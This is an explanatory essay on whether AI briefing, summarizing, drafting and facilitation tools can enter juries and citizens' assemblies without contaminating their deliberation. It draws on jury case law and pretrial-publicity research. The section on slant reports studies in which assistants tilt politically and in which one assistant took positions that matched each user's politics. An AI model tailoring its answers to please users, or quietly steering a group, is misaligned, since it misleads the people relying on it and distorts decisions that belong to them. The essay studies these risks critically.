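# Can AI assistance be allowed into deliberative forums without contaminating them?

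## What it means to contaminate a deliberating body

A deliberating body is a group of people who must reach a judgment by discussing it together. The best-known kind is the trial jury, and a newer kind is the citizens' assembly, or mini-public, a group of residents, usually picked by lot, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, count more than 1,000 assemblies and similar forums worldwide. Juries and assemblies both guard their discussions against outside influence, and both now have to decide what to do about artificial intelligence. AI can brief the members, summarize what they said, draft their joint statement or moderate their discussion. Each of these uses can help the members but can also change what they decide.

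### Closed and open records

Every deliberating body has an agreed record, the information its members are supposed to rely on. A jury's record is closed. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal judges in the western United States, the judge tells jurors that the trial will give them everything they may consider. They may not read news about the case, search the internet, visit the scene or even open a dictionary. The rule excludes even mostly accurate sources like dictionaries, partly because nobody in the courtroom can test what a juror reads at home, whereas witnesses testify under oath and the trial process tests what they say.

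An assembly's record is open but balanced. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making* call for a wide range of accurate and accessible evidence, and for speakers whom members can question and partly choose themselves. They also recommend publishing the briefing documents, having a team at arm's length from the commissioning authority run the process, and protecting members from bribery and lobbying. Because no opposing lawyers cross-examine the speakers, the balance depends heavily on whoever picks the materials.

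Outside research can therefore be misconduct for a juror but diligence for an assembly member. *Judge Declares Mistrial in Chris Brown Dog-Mauling Trial After Juror Misconduct* (Curcio, 2026) describes a trial that ended because a juror researched online and shared the results with the panel. An assembly member who did the same between meetings, and let others challenge the findings, would be doing roughly what the OECD has in mind when it recommends time for individual learning.

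### Contamination and ordinary influence

Contamination is influence on the outcome that comes from outside the agreed record and the members themselves, and that members cannot see or contest. Good evidence and persuasive members both change minds without contaminating the discussion, because the evidence is part of the record and other members can answer a colleague's arguments. A fair chairperson is a harder case, since deciding who speaks next affects where a discussion goes, but the chair does this in front of everyone and members can object.

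The phrase "the members themselves" needs a boundary, because people arrive with a lifetime of knowledge. The Supreme Court drew one for US evidence law in *Warger v. Shauers*, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Rule 606(b) bars jurors’ testimony about information that wasn’t revealed* (2014) quotes. Publicity and information about the particular case are external to the jury, while jurors' general experience is internal. Under this rule, a nurse on the jury may use what she knows about wounds, but not what she has read about this victim's wounds.

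Disclosure alone does not prevent contamination. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) list three ways a technology can violate citizens' autonomy: distorting the information they need, limiting their options without their knowledge, and pressing them toward a conclusion. Pressure can be open, and they note that a manipulative system could be fully transparent about its mechanisms and still undermine deliberation. Members who see the label "AI-generated summary" learn that a tool was used, but not what it left out.

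### Remmer and the presumption of harm

American courts have had to decide what contaminates a jury, and their starting point is the Supreme Court's decision in *Remmer v. United States* (1954). During Remmer's trial for tax evasion, an unnamed person remarked to a juror, who later became the foreman, that he could profit from a verdict in Remmer's favor. The juror told the judge, who told the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated. The judge and prosecutors apparently concluded that the remark was a joke. The defense learned of the episode from newspapers after the conviction. The lower courts refused a new trial because Remmer had not shown that the incident harmed him.

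The Supreme Court set that refusal aside. It held that any private contact with a juror during a criminal trial, about the matter before the jury, is presumptively prejudicial, meaning that courts assume it harmed the defendant unless the government proves otherwise at a hearing. The presumption does not cover contact that follows the court's known rules and directions with the full knowledge of the parties. When the case came back in 1956, the Supreme Court explained that it had ordered the hearing partly because the record showed so little about what had happened. The rule is meant for situations in which nobody can observe what happened, and it places the burden of that uncertainty on the government instead of the accused.

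### Briscoe and the technician in the jury room

*United States v. Briscoe* (2025), a federal appeals case from the Tenth Circuit, concerned something much closer to ordinary technical help. Jason Briscoe had run from a traffic stop, and his case depended largely on whether a bag containing drugs and a gun was his. Prosecutors had a video from his phone that appeared to show guns. During deliberations the jurors asked for help with the video equipment, and the court's technician spent between 5 and 20 minutes in the jury room. A juror then played the video perhaps twenty times, frame by frame, which nobody had done at trial. According to Briscoe's lawyer, jurors said afterwards that the slow motion helped them reach a unanimous verdict.

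The court declined to presume prejudice. The trial judge had announced in open court that someone would show the jury how to view electronic evidence, so the help was authorized and the parties knew of it. The judges then distinguished three earlier cases:

- In *Little* (1934), a stenographer went in to read the judge's instructions aloud. The stenographer could have misread the shorthand or stressed the wrong passage, and had presumably heard the testimony.
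- In *Freeman* (1980), an FBI agent who had testified for the prosecution ran the audio equipment, and nobody told defense counsel.
- In *Monserrate-Valentín* (2013), from another appeals court, a technician stayed in the room while the jury listened to a recording.

As far as anyone could tell, Briscoe's technician knew nothing about the case and left before the repeated viewing. The court said the video "spoke for itself."

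The decision has limited weight, partly because it is not binding precedent. Briscoe was challenging his sentence years after trial, a setting where the *Remmer* presumption may not apply, and the court left open whether later Supreme Court cases have narrowed that presumption. The evidence was also thin, since the technician did not specifically recall the visit and jurors could not say whether he had spoken. Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) stops jurors from testifying about how an outside influence affected their votes, so judges have to estimate the effect from the circumstances. A year earlier, in *United States v. Sanchez* (2024), the Tenth Circuit sent a case back over the investigation into possible improper influence after a jury had deliberated in a courtroom with an active security camera.

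The slow motion itself got little attention. In its 2025 commentary *Who's Allowed in the Jury Room?*, the National Association of Attorneys General asks whether slowing or zooming in on a video creates new facts that neither side has tested, and whether an AI "technician" might one day replay or clarify evidence for jurors. Even a neutral technician can give jurors a tool whose effects are not neutral.

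### A test for AI help

It is easy to imagine the same visit going wrong. The technician might have paused on a frame and said "that's the gun," or picked which clip to play, or stayed to listen. He might have worked for the prosecution, or come in by private arrangement with one juror. These variations give five conditions for acceptable help:

- The body's rules provide for the help, and everyone with a stake knows about it in time to object.
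- The helper has no side in the matter and no view of it.
- The helper opens up the record without rewording, ranking or explaining it.
- The helper is gone when the members start weighing.
- Somebody can check afterwards what the helper did.

The last condition comes from *Briscoe*, where the court had no log of the visit. Interviews three years later could not settle questions that a log would have answered quickly.

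AI tools enter a deliberation in five main roles, and they strain different parts of this test.

| Role | What it receives | What it returns | Main strain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing tool | Members' questions, sometimes with vetted documents | Background information and answers | Explains the record and may add to it |
| AI summarizer | Transcripts or written contributions | A shorter version, for members or decision-makers | Chooses what to keep and what to stress |
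| Drafter of group statements | Each member's opinion, then their critiques | A text offered as the group's shared position | Supplies the wording of the outcome |
| AI facilitator | The live discussion | Prompts, recaps, questions, speaking turns | Stays in the room |
| Member's own chatbot | Whatever that member types | A private answer | Nobody authorized it and others cannot see it |

The best-known AI drafter is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In the process described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), members write short opinions, the system drafts a group statement, members criticize the draft and the system revises it. Some AI facilitators are much more constrained. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform whose prompts to speakers sometimes include the least-discussed arguments,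 taken from material that people had already vetted. At the other extreme is a juror using a chatbot on a phone, which a commentary in the National Law Review calls a source "no attorney can cross-examine."

Chwalisz and colleagues regard transcription, translation and captioning as having almost no downside, because they remove chores without taking away deliberative work. The *Briscoe* test is harder to pass. A translator chooses words, which was the worry about the stenographer in *Little*. Read strictly, the test would exclude nearly every tool that produces language, and human facilitators as well, since they stay in the room by design. Assemblies accept human facilitators because members can watch them and object. So a tool that rewords the record need not contaminate deliberation, but members need some way to compare its words with the original and correct them.

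### Slant that nobody chose

The tools in these roles increasingly run on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from the words so far. A model learns to do this from a vast amount of text, and developers then adjust it toward answers that human raters prefer. Phrasing that was common in the text, or that raters liked, becomes the model's default whether or not anyone intended it.

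*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in all six training datasets it sampled. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly (0.88) with those of the resulting models. The data are the obvious explanation for the models' stances, though the correlation doesn't prove it. A user's wording can also introduce a slant. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), swapping contested terms while keeping the question the same reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for models with downloadable weights and 4.2% for closed ones.

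Developers deliberately make some of these choices through written rules and filters, and outsiders usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users differed only in their politics. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position that matched each user's politics, while xAI's Grok accommodated only conservatives. Two assembly members who asked the same assistant the same question could receive different briefings.

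### How researchers measure a shift

Steering is a systematic shift in groups' decisions caused by the tool rather than by the members' reasons or the agreed record. Detecting it means comparing groups that had the tool with similar groups that did not. Suppose 40 of 100 mock juries (research participants who hear a simulated trial) convict without a tool, and 50 of 100 convict with one. The shift is 10 percentage points. The odds of conviction, meaning convictions divided by acquittals, rise from 40/60 to 50/50, or from 0.67 to 1. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, here 1.5, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The same odds ratio can correspond to very different shifts in percentage points. If 5% of juries convict without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises that only to about 7.3%.

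A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For the invented juries, it runs from a drop of about 4 points to a rise of about 24. Because that range includes zero, even 200 juries of twelve, or 2,400 people, would not rule out the possibility that the tool had no effect. Larger counts narrow the range. In one training dataset, Ceron and colleagues counted 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones, a simple ratio of 1.77 with an interval from 1.73 to 1.82. That interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for mistakes by their classifier, which identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a test set of news articles.

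### Where the jury comparison is weak

Much of the evidence on outside influence concerns pretrial publicity, the media coverage of a case that jurors see before the trial. Publicity is uninvited and usually partisan, whereas an AI tool is chosen by the organizers and presented as neutral. Jurors can recognize a lurid headline as something they were not supposed to see, and a judge can tell them to ignore it, but members of a deliberative forum have no such cue with a tool their own organizers supplied. *Agora* (2026), a paper on a tool for practicing consensus-finding, notes that participants in the Habermas Machine research often rated the AI's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators. But Chwalisz and colleagues also describe a growing backlash against AI in Europe and North America, and some members may discount anything an AI produces. We cannot predict from publicity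 studies which reaction will prevail in a given forum.

AI can influence people even when its text isn't presented as partisan. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people in which those who read AI summaries on mock search pages moved toward the summary's stance, and the effect varied with their general trust in AI. Those readers had no fellow members to argue with, though.

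Publicity reaches some jurors and misses others, so a juror who never saw the coverage can challenge one who did. A shared AI summary gives every member of an assembly the same wording at once, perhaps leaving nobody with a different version. An assembly's outcomes are also harder to compare, because a jury returns one of a few verdicts while an assembly writes recommendations that can shift in emphasis without any vote changing. The AI case is easier in one respect, because organizers can log everything a tool produced and run it again with different inputs. A court can't do that with the newspapers a juror half remembers.

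## What jurors learn before a trial and whether deliberation corrects it

Jurors in prominent cases often know something about the case before the trial, and courts rely partly on the other jurors to correct them. According to Palo Alto University's *Bias in the eye of the beholder*, a summary of a 2020 jury experiment, courts assume that discussion lets jurors correct errors, reject irrelevant information and control their biases. Psychologists have tested that assumption for decades, with mixed results. Whether it holds also matters for citizens' assemblies, whose members may read an AI-written briefing before they meet.

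### How early information colors later evidence

Jurors hear a trial in pieces and have to assemble them into an account of what happened. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie called their theory of this process the story model. According to Palo Alto University, jurors build a narrative from the trial and from what they already knew or believed, then use it to interpret what they hear next. Pretrial publicity can start this narrative and fill gaps in the testimony. For example, a babysitter might be on trial for the death of an infant who, she says, fell off a couch. A juror who has read that another child died in her care may interpret the medical testimony differently from one who has read that the infant's parents had criminal records.

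In a related effect called predecisional distortion, jurors form a tentative preference early, then interpret later evidence as more favorable to that side than it is. Curley, Munro and Dror (2022), in *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, review two experiments by Carlson and Russo in which participants tended to do this, one with students and one with people selected for jury duty. However, Curley and colleagues also cite a study in which prior bias swayed jurors when the evidence was ambiguous but not when it clearly favored the prosecution. They think contested trials are almost inherently ambiguous, since suspects facing strong evidence often confess and weak cases rarely reach court.

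Publicity also affects how much jurors trust the people involved. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough gave mock jurors articles for or against a defendant, or unrelated articles, and showed them a videotaped murder trial a week later. The favorable and unfavorable articles both changed verdicts, jurors' anger, the defendant's credibility and predecisional distortion.

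Emotional details in news coverage may affect verdicts more than factual ones. *Personal Beliefs and Public Print* (Locatelli, 2011), a dissertation that reviews this research, describes a study of a real fraud case in England. Participants reported what they remembered from the news, then watched six hours of re-enacted trial over several days. Those who had remembered emotional details, such as the effect on the victims, were more likely to convict. Remembering factual details, such as the sums of money, made no difference.

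Jurors can also forget where they learned something. In a 2007 experiment by Ruva, McEvoy and Bryant, which Locatelli describes, jurors who had been exposed to pretrial publicity and then deliberated were more likely than unexposed jurors to mistake publicity for trial evidence. Exposed jurors who listed trial facts on their own did not make this mistake. Discussion may have caused the confusion, since a detail another juror mentions sounds like something a witness said. A juror who remembers an article as testimony cannot set it aside, and the other jurors may not notice the mistake either.

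News coverage can influence jurors even when it concerns a different case. Greene and Loftus were running an eyewitness study, published in 1984, when their conviction rates suddenly dropped. Many participants said they had acquitted because of recent news about a man named Titus, who went free after it emerged that the victim had misidentified him. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Warger*, such knowledge would probably count as general experience, which jurors may use.

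### How large the effect is

A 1999 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues statistically combined the results of the early experiments. Huckstepp (2019), in *Pretrial Publicity and Juror Perception of Defendant Culpability*, reports that it covered 44 tests from 23 articles from 1966 to 1997, with 5,755 participants. People who had seen pro-prosecution publicity were more likely to find the defendant guilty. The bias was larger in murder and sexual assault cases, when the coverage contained several facts about the defendant and the crime, and when researchers used realistic materials.

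Locatelli, Fulero and Kluwe later pooled 99 studies, separating judgments made before the trial evidence from those made after it. The average correlation between negative publicity and judgments of guilt was 0.32 before the evidence (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40) and 0.16 after it (0.12 to 0.21). If half of a large group of jurors saw the publicity and half of the whole group voted to convict, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that about 58% of the exposed jurors voted to convict, against 42% of the others. At 0.32, the figures would be 66% and 34%. Hearing the trial seems to remove about half of the bias, although the two averages come partly from different studies.

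The effect also varies a lot between studies. Locatelli estimated that the true effect in a single study could plausibly lie between -0.22 and 0.55, so damaging coverage should have no effect in some studies and help the defendant in a few. People's beliefs about the published fact may explain some of this variation. In her own experiment, under standard jury instructions, news of a prior record raised guilt ratings among people who strongly believed that a record indicates guilt, and lowered them among people who doubted it.

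After the trial, the effect was largest in studies with moderately strong evidence and in homicide cases. It was smaller for sex offenses and when researchers presented the trial more realistically. In Steblay's analysis, by contrast, sexual assault cases and realistic materials were associated with larger effects. The two analyses may have measured realism differently, since researchers can make the articles, the trial, or both lifelike.

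The pooled results don't settle whether deliberation helps. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a master's thesis at Purdue University, analyzed 98 effects and found that coverage can push perceptions of guilt in either direction. The size of the effect depended partly on whether researchers measured individual jurors or whole juries. Locatelli, however, found no significant difference between studies with and without deliberation.

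### What happened on mixed juries

Most earlier experiments gave everyone on a mock jury the same articles, so they could not show what happens when exposed jurors meet unexposed ones. Christine Ruva, a psychologist at the University of South Florida, and her colleagues ran two experiments that tested this.

In the first, *Keep Your Bias to Yourself* (2017), summarized by Palo Alto University, Ruva and Christina Guenther gave students articles damaging to a woman accused of murdering her husband, articles damaging to the husband, or irrelevant articles. About a week later the students watched her trial and deliberated on juries of four to six. The analysis covered 648 jurors and 126 juries. On "pure" juries everyone had read the same kind of article, while "mixed" juries were split about evenly between two kinds.

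Before discussion, 68% of the jurors who had read against the defendant voted guilty, and 74% of those who had read against her husband voted not guilty. Pure juries mostly preserved these leanings. Mixing changed them, in ways that were sometimes welcome and sometimes not:

- Among jurors who had read against the husband, 84% voted not guilty after deliberating on pure juries, but only 64% did so after deliberating on mixed ones. Ruva and Guenther read this as a reduction in bias.
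- When half the jury had read against the defendant and the other half had read nothing relevant, the jury's judgments closely resembled those of juries on which everyone had read against her. The unexposed jurors gave higher guilt ratings than similar jurors on juries with no exposure at all.

Deliberating with differently informed people had no detectable effect on how jurors interpreted the evidence or how often they misremembered publicity as testimony, although jurors in every group remembered the trial well. Jurors could evidently change their votes without changing their biased view of what the trial had established.

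For the second experiment, *Your Bias is Rubbing Off on Me* (Ruva and Coy, 2020) used the babysitter case described above, the California prosecution of Debra Cummings. A week after reading articles, 495 students watched 21 minutes of edited trial video and deliberated for 25 minutes in 96 juries. The articles against Cummings mentioned the other child who had died in her care. The articles against the prosecution described the parents' criminal past and apparent lack of concern about the baby's injuries.

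The University of South Florida's *Pretrial Publicity Hinders Prosecutors' Ability to Prove Guilt* reports verdicts from 16 juries in each arrangement. Juries acquitted every time when all members had read the articles against the parents, and 81% of the time when only some had. The articles against Cummings were much weaker, and juries convicted only 38% of the time even when all members had read them.

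Deliberation partly corrected for what jurors had read. Jurors who had read articles against Cummings were less likely to vote guilty after deliberating than before, and so were jurors who had read nothing about the case. Afterward, the two groups' votes did not differ significantly. Ruva and Coy call this a leniency shift and suggest that talking about reasonable doubt moves jurors toward acquittal. But on pure juries, deliberation increased the bias in exposed jurors' ratings of how believable Cummings and the parents were. The effect of the articles against the parents may have been harder to correct because they suggested another culprit, which gave jurors a complete alternative story.

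The university concluded that publicity is more likely to produce acquittals than convictions. One case and 16 student juries per arrangement are limited support for that conclusion, especially since between two and four juries failed to reach a verdict in four of the six arrangements. In the 2017 experiment, by contrast, the coverage that spread was damaging to the defendant.

Recordings of deliberations suggest how bias from pretrial publicity can spread to jurors who never saw it. *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) analyzed 30 mock deliberations and found that jurors exposed to publicity against the defendant were more likely than others to discuss ambiguous facts in ways that supported the prosecution. *What Drives a Jury's Deliberation?* (2022), with 63 juries, found that publicity against the victim similarly tilted the discussion of evidence toward the defense. An unexposed juror hears arguments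 about genuine evidence and has little reason to suspect that an article influenced them. Ruva's research suggests that when jurors do mention the publicity, the others usually don't object.

### Why groups can magnify a small leaning

Other experiments suggest that deliberation reduces the effect of what jurors learn before a trial. Locatelli lists Burke (2000) among these. Burke's participants read advance reports of the evidence, watched a trial and deliberated in groups of four to seven. Afterwards, only those who had read about an eyewitness gave any guilty verdicts. But Shaw and Skolnick (2004) found that advance reports of physical evidence raised guilty judgments only after participants had deliberated. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990), who recruited mostly jury-eligible community members, also found stronger effects among people who deliberated than among those who decided alone.

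Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999) offer a partial explanation. In their experiment, discussion lowered guilty judgments when the prosecution's case was weak and raised them when it was moderately strong. Groups tended to move further toward the side most members already favored, so a bias that changes which side has the majority can change the verdict.

To see how much pretrial publicity could matter, suppose that each of 12 jurors independently has a 0.5 probability of leaning guilty at the start of deliberation, and that publicity raises this probability to 0.6.

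| Each juror's chance of leaning guilty | Guilty majority (7 or more) | Even split | Not-guilty majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 23% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 18% | 16% |

(Rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.) Twelve jurors can lean in 4,096 equally likely combinations. Of these, 924 are even splits and half of the rest have guilty majorities, which gives the 39%. Raising each juror's chance of leaning guilty from 50% to 60% raises the chance of an initial guilty majority by 28 percentage points.

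Kalven and Zeisel, whose 1966 book began modern jury research, found that the majority at the start of deliberation prevailed in over 90% of trials, and Locatelli notes that later experiments and field studies agree. If we set the figure at exactly 90%, divide evenly split juries equally between conviction and acquittal, and ignore hung juries, a 10-point bias in individual jurors raises the model's conviction rate from 50% to about 70%, even though no juror persuades another unfairly.

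The model's result depends heavily on its assumption that jurors' leanings are independent. Real jurors hear the same witnesses, and many read the same newspapers, so their leanings tend to be correlated. If all 12 always leaned the same way, the chance of a guilty majority would rise only from 50% to 60%. Real juries should fall somewhere between that case and full independence. The model also ignores the leniency shift, which suggests that majorities for acquittal win more easily than majorities for conviction.

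The same bias has a larger effect in a larger group. With six independent jurors, the chance of a guilty majority rises from 34% to 54%, a shift of 20 points rather than 28, so experiments with juries of four to six may understate how much a full jury magnifies a bias. In an assembly of 100 members deciding by simple majority, the same change in individual leanings would raise one side's chance of starting with a majority from 46% to 97%. Shared influences would reduce that shift in practice, but a small bias that reaches every member can still have a large effect.

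### Whether the laboratory exaggerates

Jon Bruschke, a communication scholar at California State University, Fullerton, thinks the effect of pretrial publicity is overstated. In *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, published by the university, he argues that people forget most of what they read. He cites a study in which participants read three front-page stories that named a drug dealer 17 times, and two weeks later only one person could recall the name. Laboratory studies usually put days or weeks between the articles and the trial, while real cases often take six months to two years. Bruschke also expects jurors' intense attention to trial evidence to override earlier coverage. He doesn't think any one design choice invalidates the studies, but he thinks they all push the measured effect upward.

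His evidence from real trials is harder to reconcile with a strong effect. His 1999 study with Loges of federal murder trials found the same conviction rate in cases with high publicity and cases with none, and the highest rate in cases with a little. But convicted defendants received longer sentences when their cases had more publicity. A 2004 study of murder and bank robbery cases in Atlanta, Los Angeles and Detroit found similar results.

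These studies also have problems. As Locatelli points out, Bruschke and Loges counted articles without recording whether they were hostile to the defendant. Cases that attract reporters probably also differ from other cases in the strength of the evidence and the quality of the lawyers, which could hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. Devine and colleagues (2009) tried to account for evidence strength in Indiana by asking judges and attorneys how strong the evidence was. Publicity was still related to verdicts after this adjustment, but when they divided the cases into weak, moderate and strong, the relationship was significant only in the moderate ones. That fits the laboratory pattern and would explain why a study that mixes all kinds of cases might find nothing.

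Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*, addressed Bruschke's complaints about delay and artificial materials more directly. They used the real prosecution of three New York police officers over the fatal shooting of Sean Bell. Their 115 participants from New York had come across coverage of the case in daily life since the shooting, about 14 months earlier. Another 156 participants, from Boston, received selected articles from the researchers two weeks before the trial. Both groups followed the case online in six sessions over 10 weeks, reading new testimony as the trial progressed.

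In New York, 72.4% of participants classed as biased toward the prosecution found the officers guilty on at least one count, compared with 40.6% of those classed as biased toward the defense. In Boston, the figures were 62.8% and 40%. The effect of slant did not differ significantly between the cities, and it lasted through the evidence and the judge's instructions. The journal version, *Examining pretrial publicity in a shadow jury paradigm* (2014), adds that people who saw more coverage were more biased.

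This is good evidence that a slant can survive a long delay, but it answers only part of Bruschke's argument. The researchers did not assign the New Yorkers to the coverage they saw. In a response published with the article, the trial consultant Ken Broda-Bahm warned that skeptics could read the New York result as showing only that people who started out biased stayed biased. He also noted that each session was a summary of about 30 minutes, far less than a juror would hear in court. The study reported only individual verdicts, so it doesn't show whether discussion would have helped.

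Other laboratory results are weak evidence. Huckstepp showed some of his 131 participants a Facebook post slanted toward one side of a murder case and found no difference in guilt ratings or verdicts. With five groups of about 26 people, he could easily have missed a moderate effect, although one post may also be too little to matter. Freedman, Martin and Mota (1998) suspected a different artifact. In their experiments, publicity influenced final judgments only when researchers had asked participants for an opinion before the trial, which may have committed them to it. Locatelli found that asking beforehand made no significant difference across her 68 post-trial effects.

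### Questioning jurors, delay and moving the trial

Judges can tell jurors to disregard publicity, and they can also try to keep people who have seen it off the jury, usually through voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors before a trial. Judges often ask the whole group whether anyone has heard about the case, and jurors may answer only yes or no. Courts do not exclude everyone who says yes. In the 1807 treason trial of Aaron Burr, the court held that knowing about a case does not disqualify a juror, and that the objecting side must show actual bias.

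Christine Ruva's chapter in Miller and Bornstein's *Advances in Psychology and Law* (2018) describes how little the US Constitution requires judges to question jurors about what they already know of a case. In *Mu'Min v. Virginia* (1991), a murder case, eight of the 12 jurors said they had seen or heard something about it. The trial judge refused to ask what, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Courts therefore rely heavily on jurors' own assurances that they are impartial, and the evidence that these assurances are reliable is poor. Huckstepp cites community surveys in which some people who had prejudged a case still believed they could be impartial.

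Jury selection can even make the problem worse. Prosecutors in death penalty cases may exclude people whose objections to execution would prevent them from doing their duty as jurors. Butler (2007), whose experiment Locatelli describes, found that the people who remained eligible were more likely to pay attention to publicity and remember it, and more likely to believe the defendant guilty. They were also more confident that the defendant would get a fair trial. Curley and colleagues recommend selecting varied juries whose members can challenge one another's biases. The 2017 experiment partly supports this idea but also shows its risk, because jurors who had seen no publicity tended to absorb the bias of those who had.

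A judge can also postpone the trial, which lawyers call a continuance, to let memories fade. Kramer, Kerr and Carroll found that a delay reduced the effect of factual publicity, such as reports of prior convictions, but not of emotional publicity. In the Bell study, the slant was still present about 14 months after the shooting. A delay doesn't prevent the new coverage that often begins with the trial.

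Moving the trial, or bringing in jurors from elsewhere, is more likely to produce jurors who know nothing about the case. In the Bell study, 85% of the New York participants were familiar with the case, compared with 5% of those in Boston. Nietzel and Dillehay (1983) found the same pattern in community surveys, where residents of the trial county knew more about the case than people elsewhere and were more likely to think the defendant guilty. A short move may not be enough, though. In *Irvin v. Dowd* (1961), the trial had been moved once, but the publicity had reached the new location too, and the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. Online coverage makes it harder to find a place the publicity hasn't reached.

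Courts rarely move trials, partly because it is expensive and partly because communities want local crimes tried locally. Palo Alto University's *Extra! Extra! Read all about it*, which summarizes a 2018 study of news coverage in death penalty cases, reports that moves are rare in those cases too, even though the coverage tends to be highly negative and sensational. Kerr (1994), in *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, concluded that research casts doubt on delay, extensive questioning, instructions and self-policing during deliberation, but he did not include moving the trial among the doubtful remedies.

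Educating jurors about bias is a newer idea. The federal court for the Western District of Washington made a video to reduce jurors' implicit biases, attitudes that affect their judgment without their noticing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Trial by Tabloid*, tested whether the video also reduces the effect of pretrial publicity. They randomly assigned 330 undergraduates to read publicity or unrelated articles and, about nine days later, showed some of them the video before a murder trial. The publicity made people more likely to convict, and the video did not reduce the effect. The court had not designed the video to counter publicity, and the researchers suggest that a lesson tailored to publicity might work better.

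Courts usually combine several remedies for pretrial publicity, and Bruschke and Loges argue that remedies that fail individually might work together. In 1986 Carroll and colleagues proposed testing the combination by comparing three groups: one that sees no publicity, one that sees it, and one that sees it and then goes through the full set of remedies. Twenty-five years later, Locatelli found that researchers still rarely studied multiple remedies together.

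## Whether instructions to disregard and warnings about AI bias work

The easiest way to deal with information that a jury should not have is to tell the jurors to ignore it. American judges do this in two ways. With an instruction to disregard, the judge tells jurors to ignore testimony or an exhibit they have already encountered but that the rules of evidence exclude. With a limiting instruction, the judge lets jurors use a piece of evidence for one purpose but not another. For example, they might use a detective's accusation in a recorded interview to make sense of the suspect's reply, but not as evidence of guilt. A warning that an AI tool may be biased works in the same way, because readers still see the material and have to correct for the problem themselves.

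Courts presume that jurors follow these instructions. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, which reprints part of a legal brief against relying on them, traces the presumption to an 1880 Supreme Court case. The Court made one well-known exception in *Bruton v. United States* (1968), holding that an instruction is not enough protection when the jury hears a codefendant's confession that implicates the defendant and the codefendant does not testify. Many lawyers doubt the presumption in ordinary cases too. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1949 that all lawyers knew it to be "unmitigated fiction."

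### Why disregarding is hard

People may be unable to remove the effect of something they have heard. Under the story model, information that jurors have built into their account of the case affects how they interpret the rest. Suppose jurors hear a confession and then find the defendant's alibi witness unconvincing. If the judge strikes the confession, they can stop citing it, but they may still find the witness unconvincing. The legal scholar Dan Simon, quoted by Temple Law School, argues that many social judgments happen automatically and that people can't turn information on and off at will.

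People may also be unwilling to disregard information. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally "Biased"*, told participants in their experiments to ignore something they had learned. In two of the studies, most participants said they wanted to use it. In another, the information affected only the people who wanted to use it. A juror who convicts on a confession they were told to disregard may be trying to reach the right answer, since a truthful confession is good evidence of guilt no matter how the police got it.

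Finally, the instruction itself can draw attention to the evidence. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes two theories of how this happens. One holds that people become more sensitive to a thought when they try to suppress it while their minds are busy, as jurors' minds are during a long trial. The other, called reactance, holds that people push back when somebody restricts their freedom to decide. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of Chicago found that mock jurors who heard that a defendant was insured awarded more money when the judge told them to disregard the insurance than when nobody objected to it.

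These explanations call for different remedies. If jurors cannot remove the effect, the only real protection is to keep the information from them. If they are unwilling to disregard it, a good reason might persuade them. If the instruction strengthens the effect, a lawyer may do better not to object. A Michigan appeals court excused John Poole's lawyer on this last ground for not objecting to an inadmissible statement by Poole's uncle, because an instruction would probably have drawn the jury's attention to the remark.

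### What the jury experiments found

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not eliminate the effect. In a passage that Temple Law School quotes, they describe the remaining effect as small but robust. Jurors may comply better when the judge gives a reason for excluding the evidence. For evidence that favored the prosecution, instructions worked worst when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

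The judge's reason for excluding evidence affects whether jurors disregard it. Sandberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, in which mock jurors were more likely to convict when told that a wiretap was excluded as illegal rather than as unreliable. An illegal recording may still be accurate, so a juror who wants the truth has less reason to ignore it. In *Disentangling the Evidence*, a similar experiment with a murder case, mock jurors disregarded a wiretap that the judge had excluded as unreliable.

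Whether people can disregard evidence also depends on the kind of evidence. In *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence*, Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors could ignore neutral inadmissible evidence but not unusual evidence. Vivid details are presumably harder to forget and more tempting to use.

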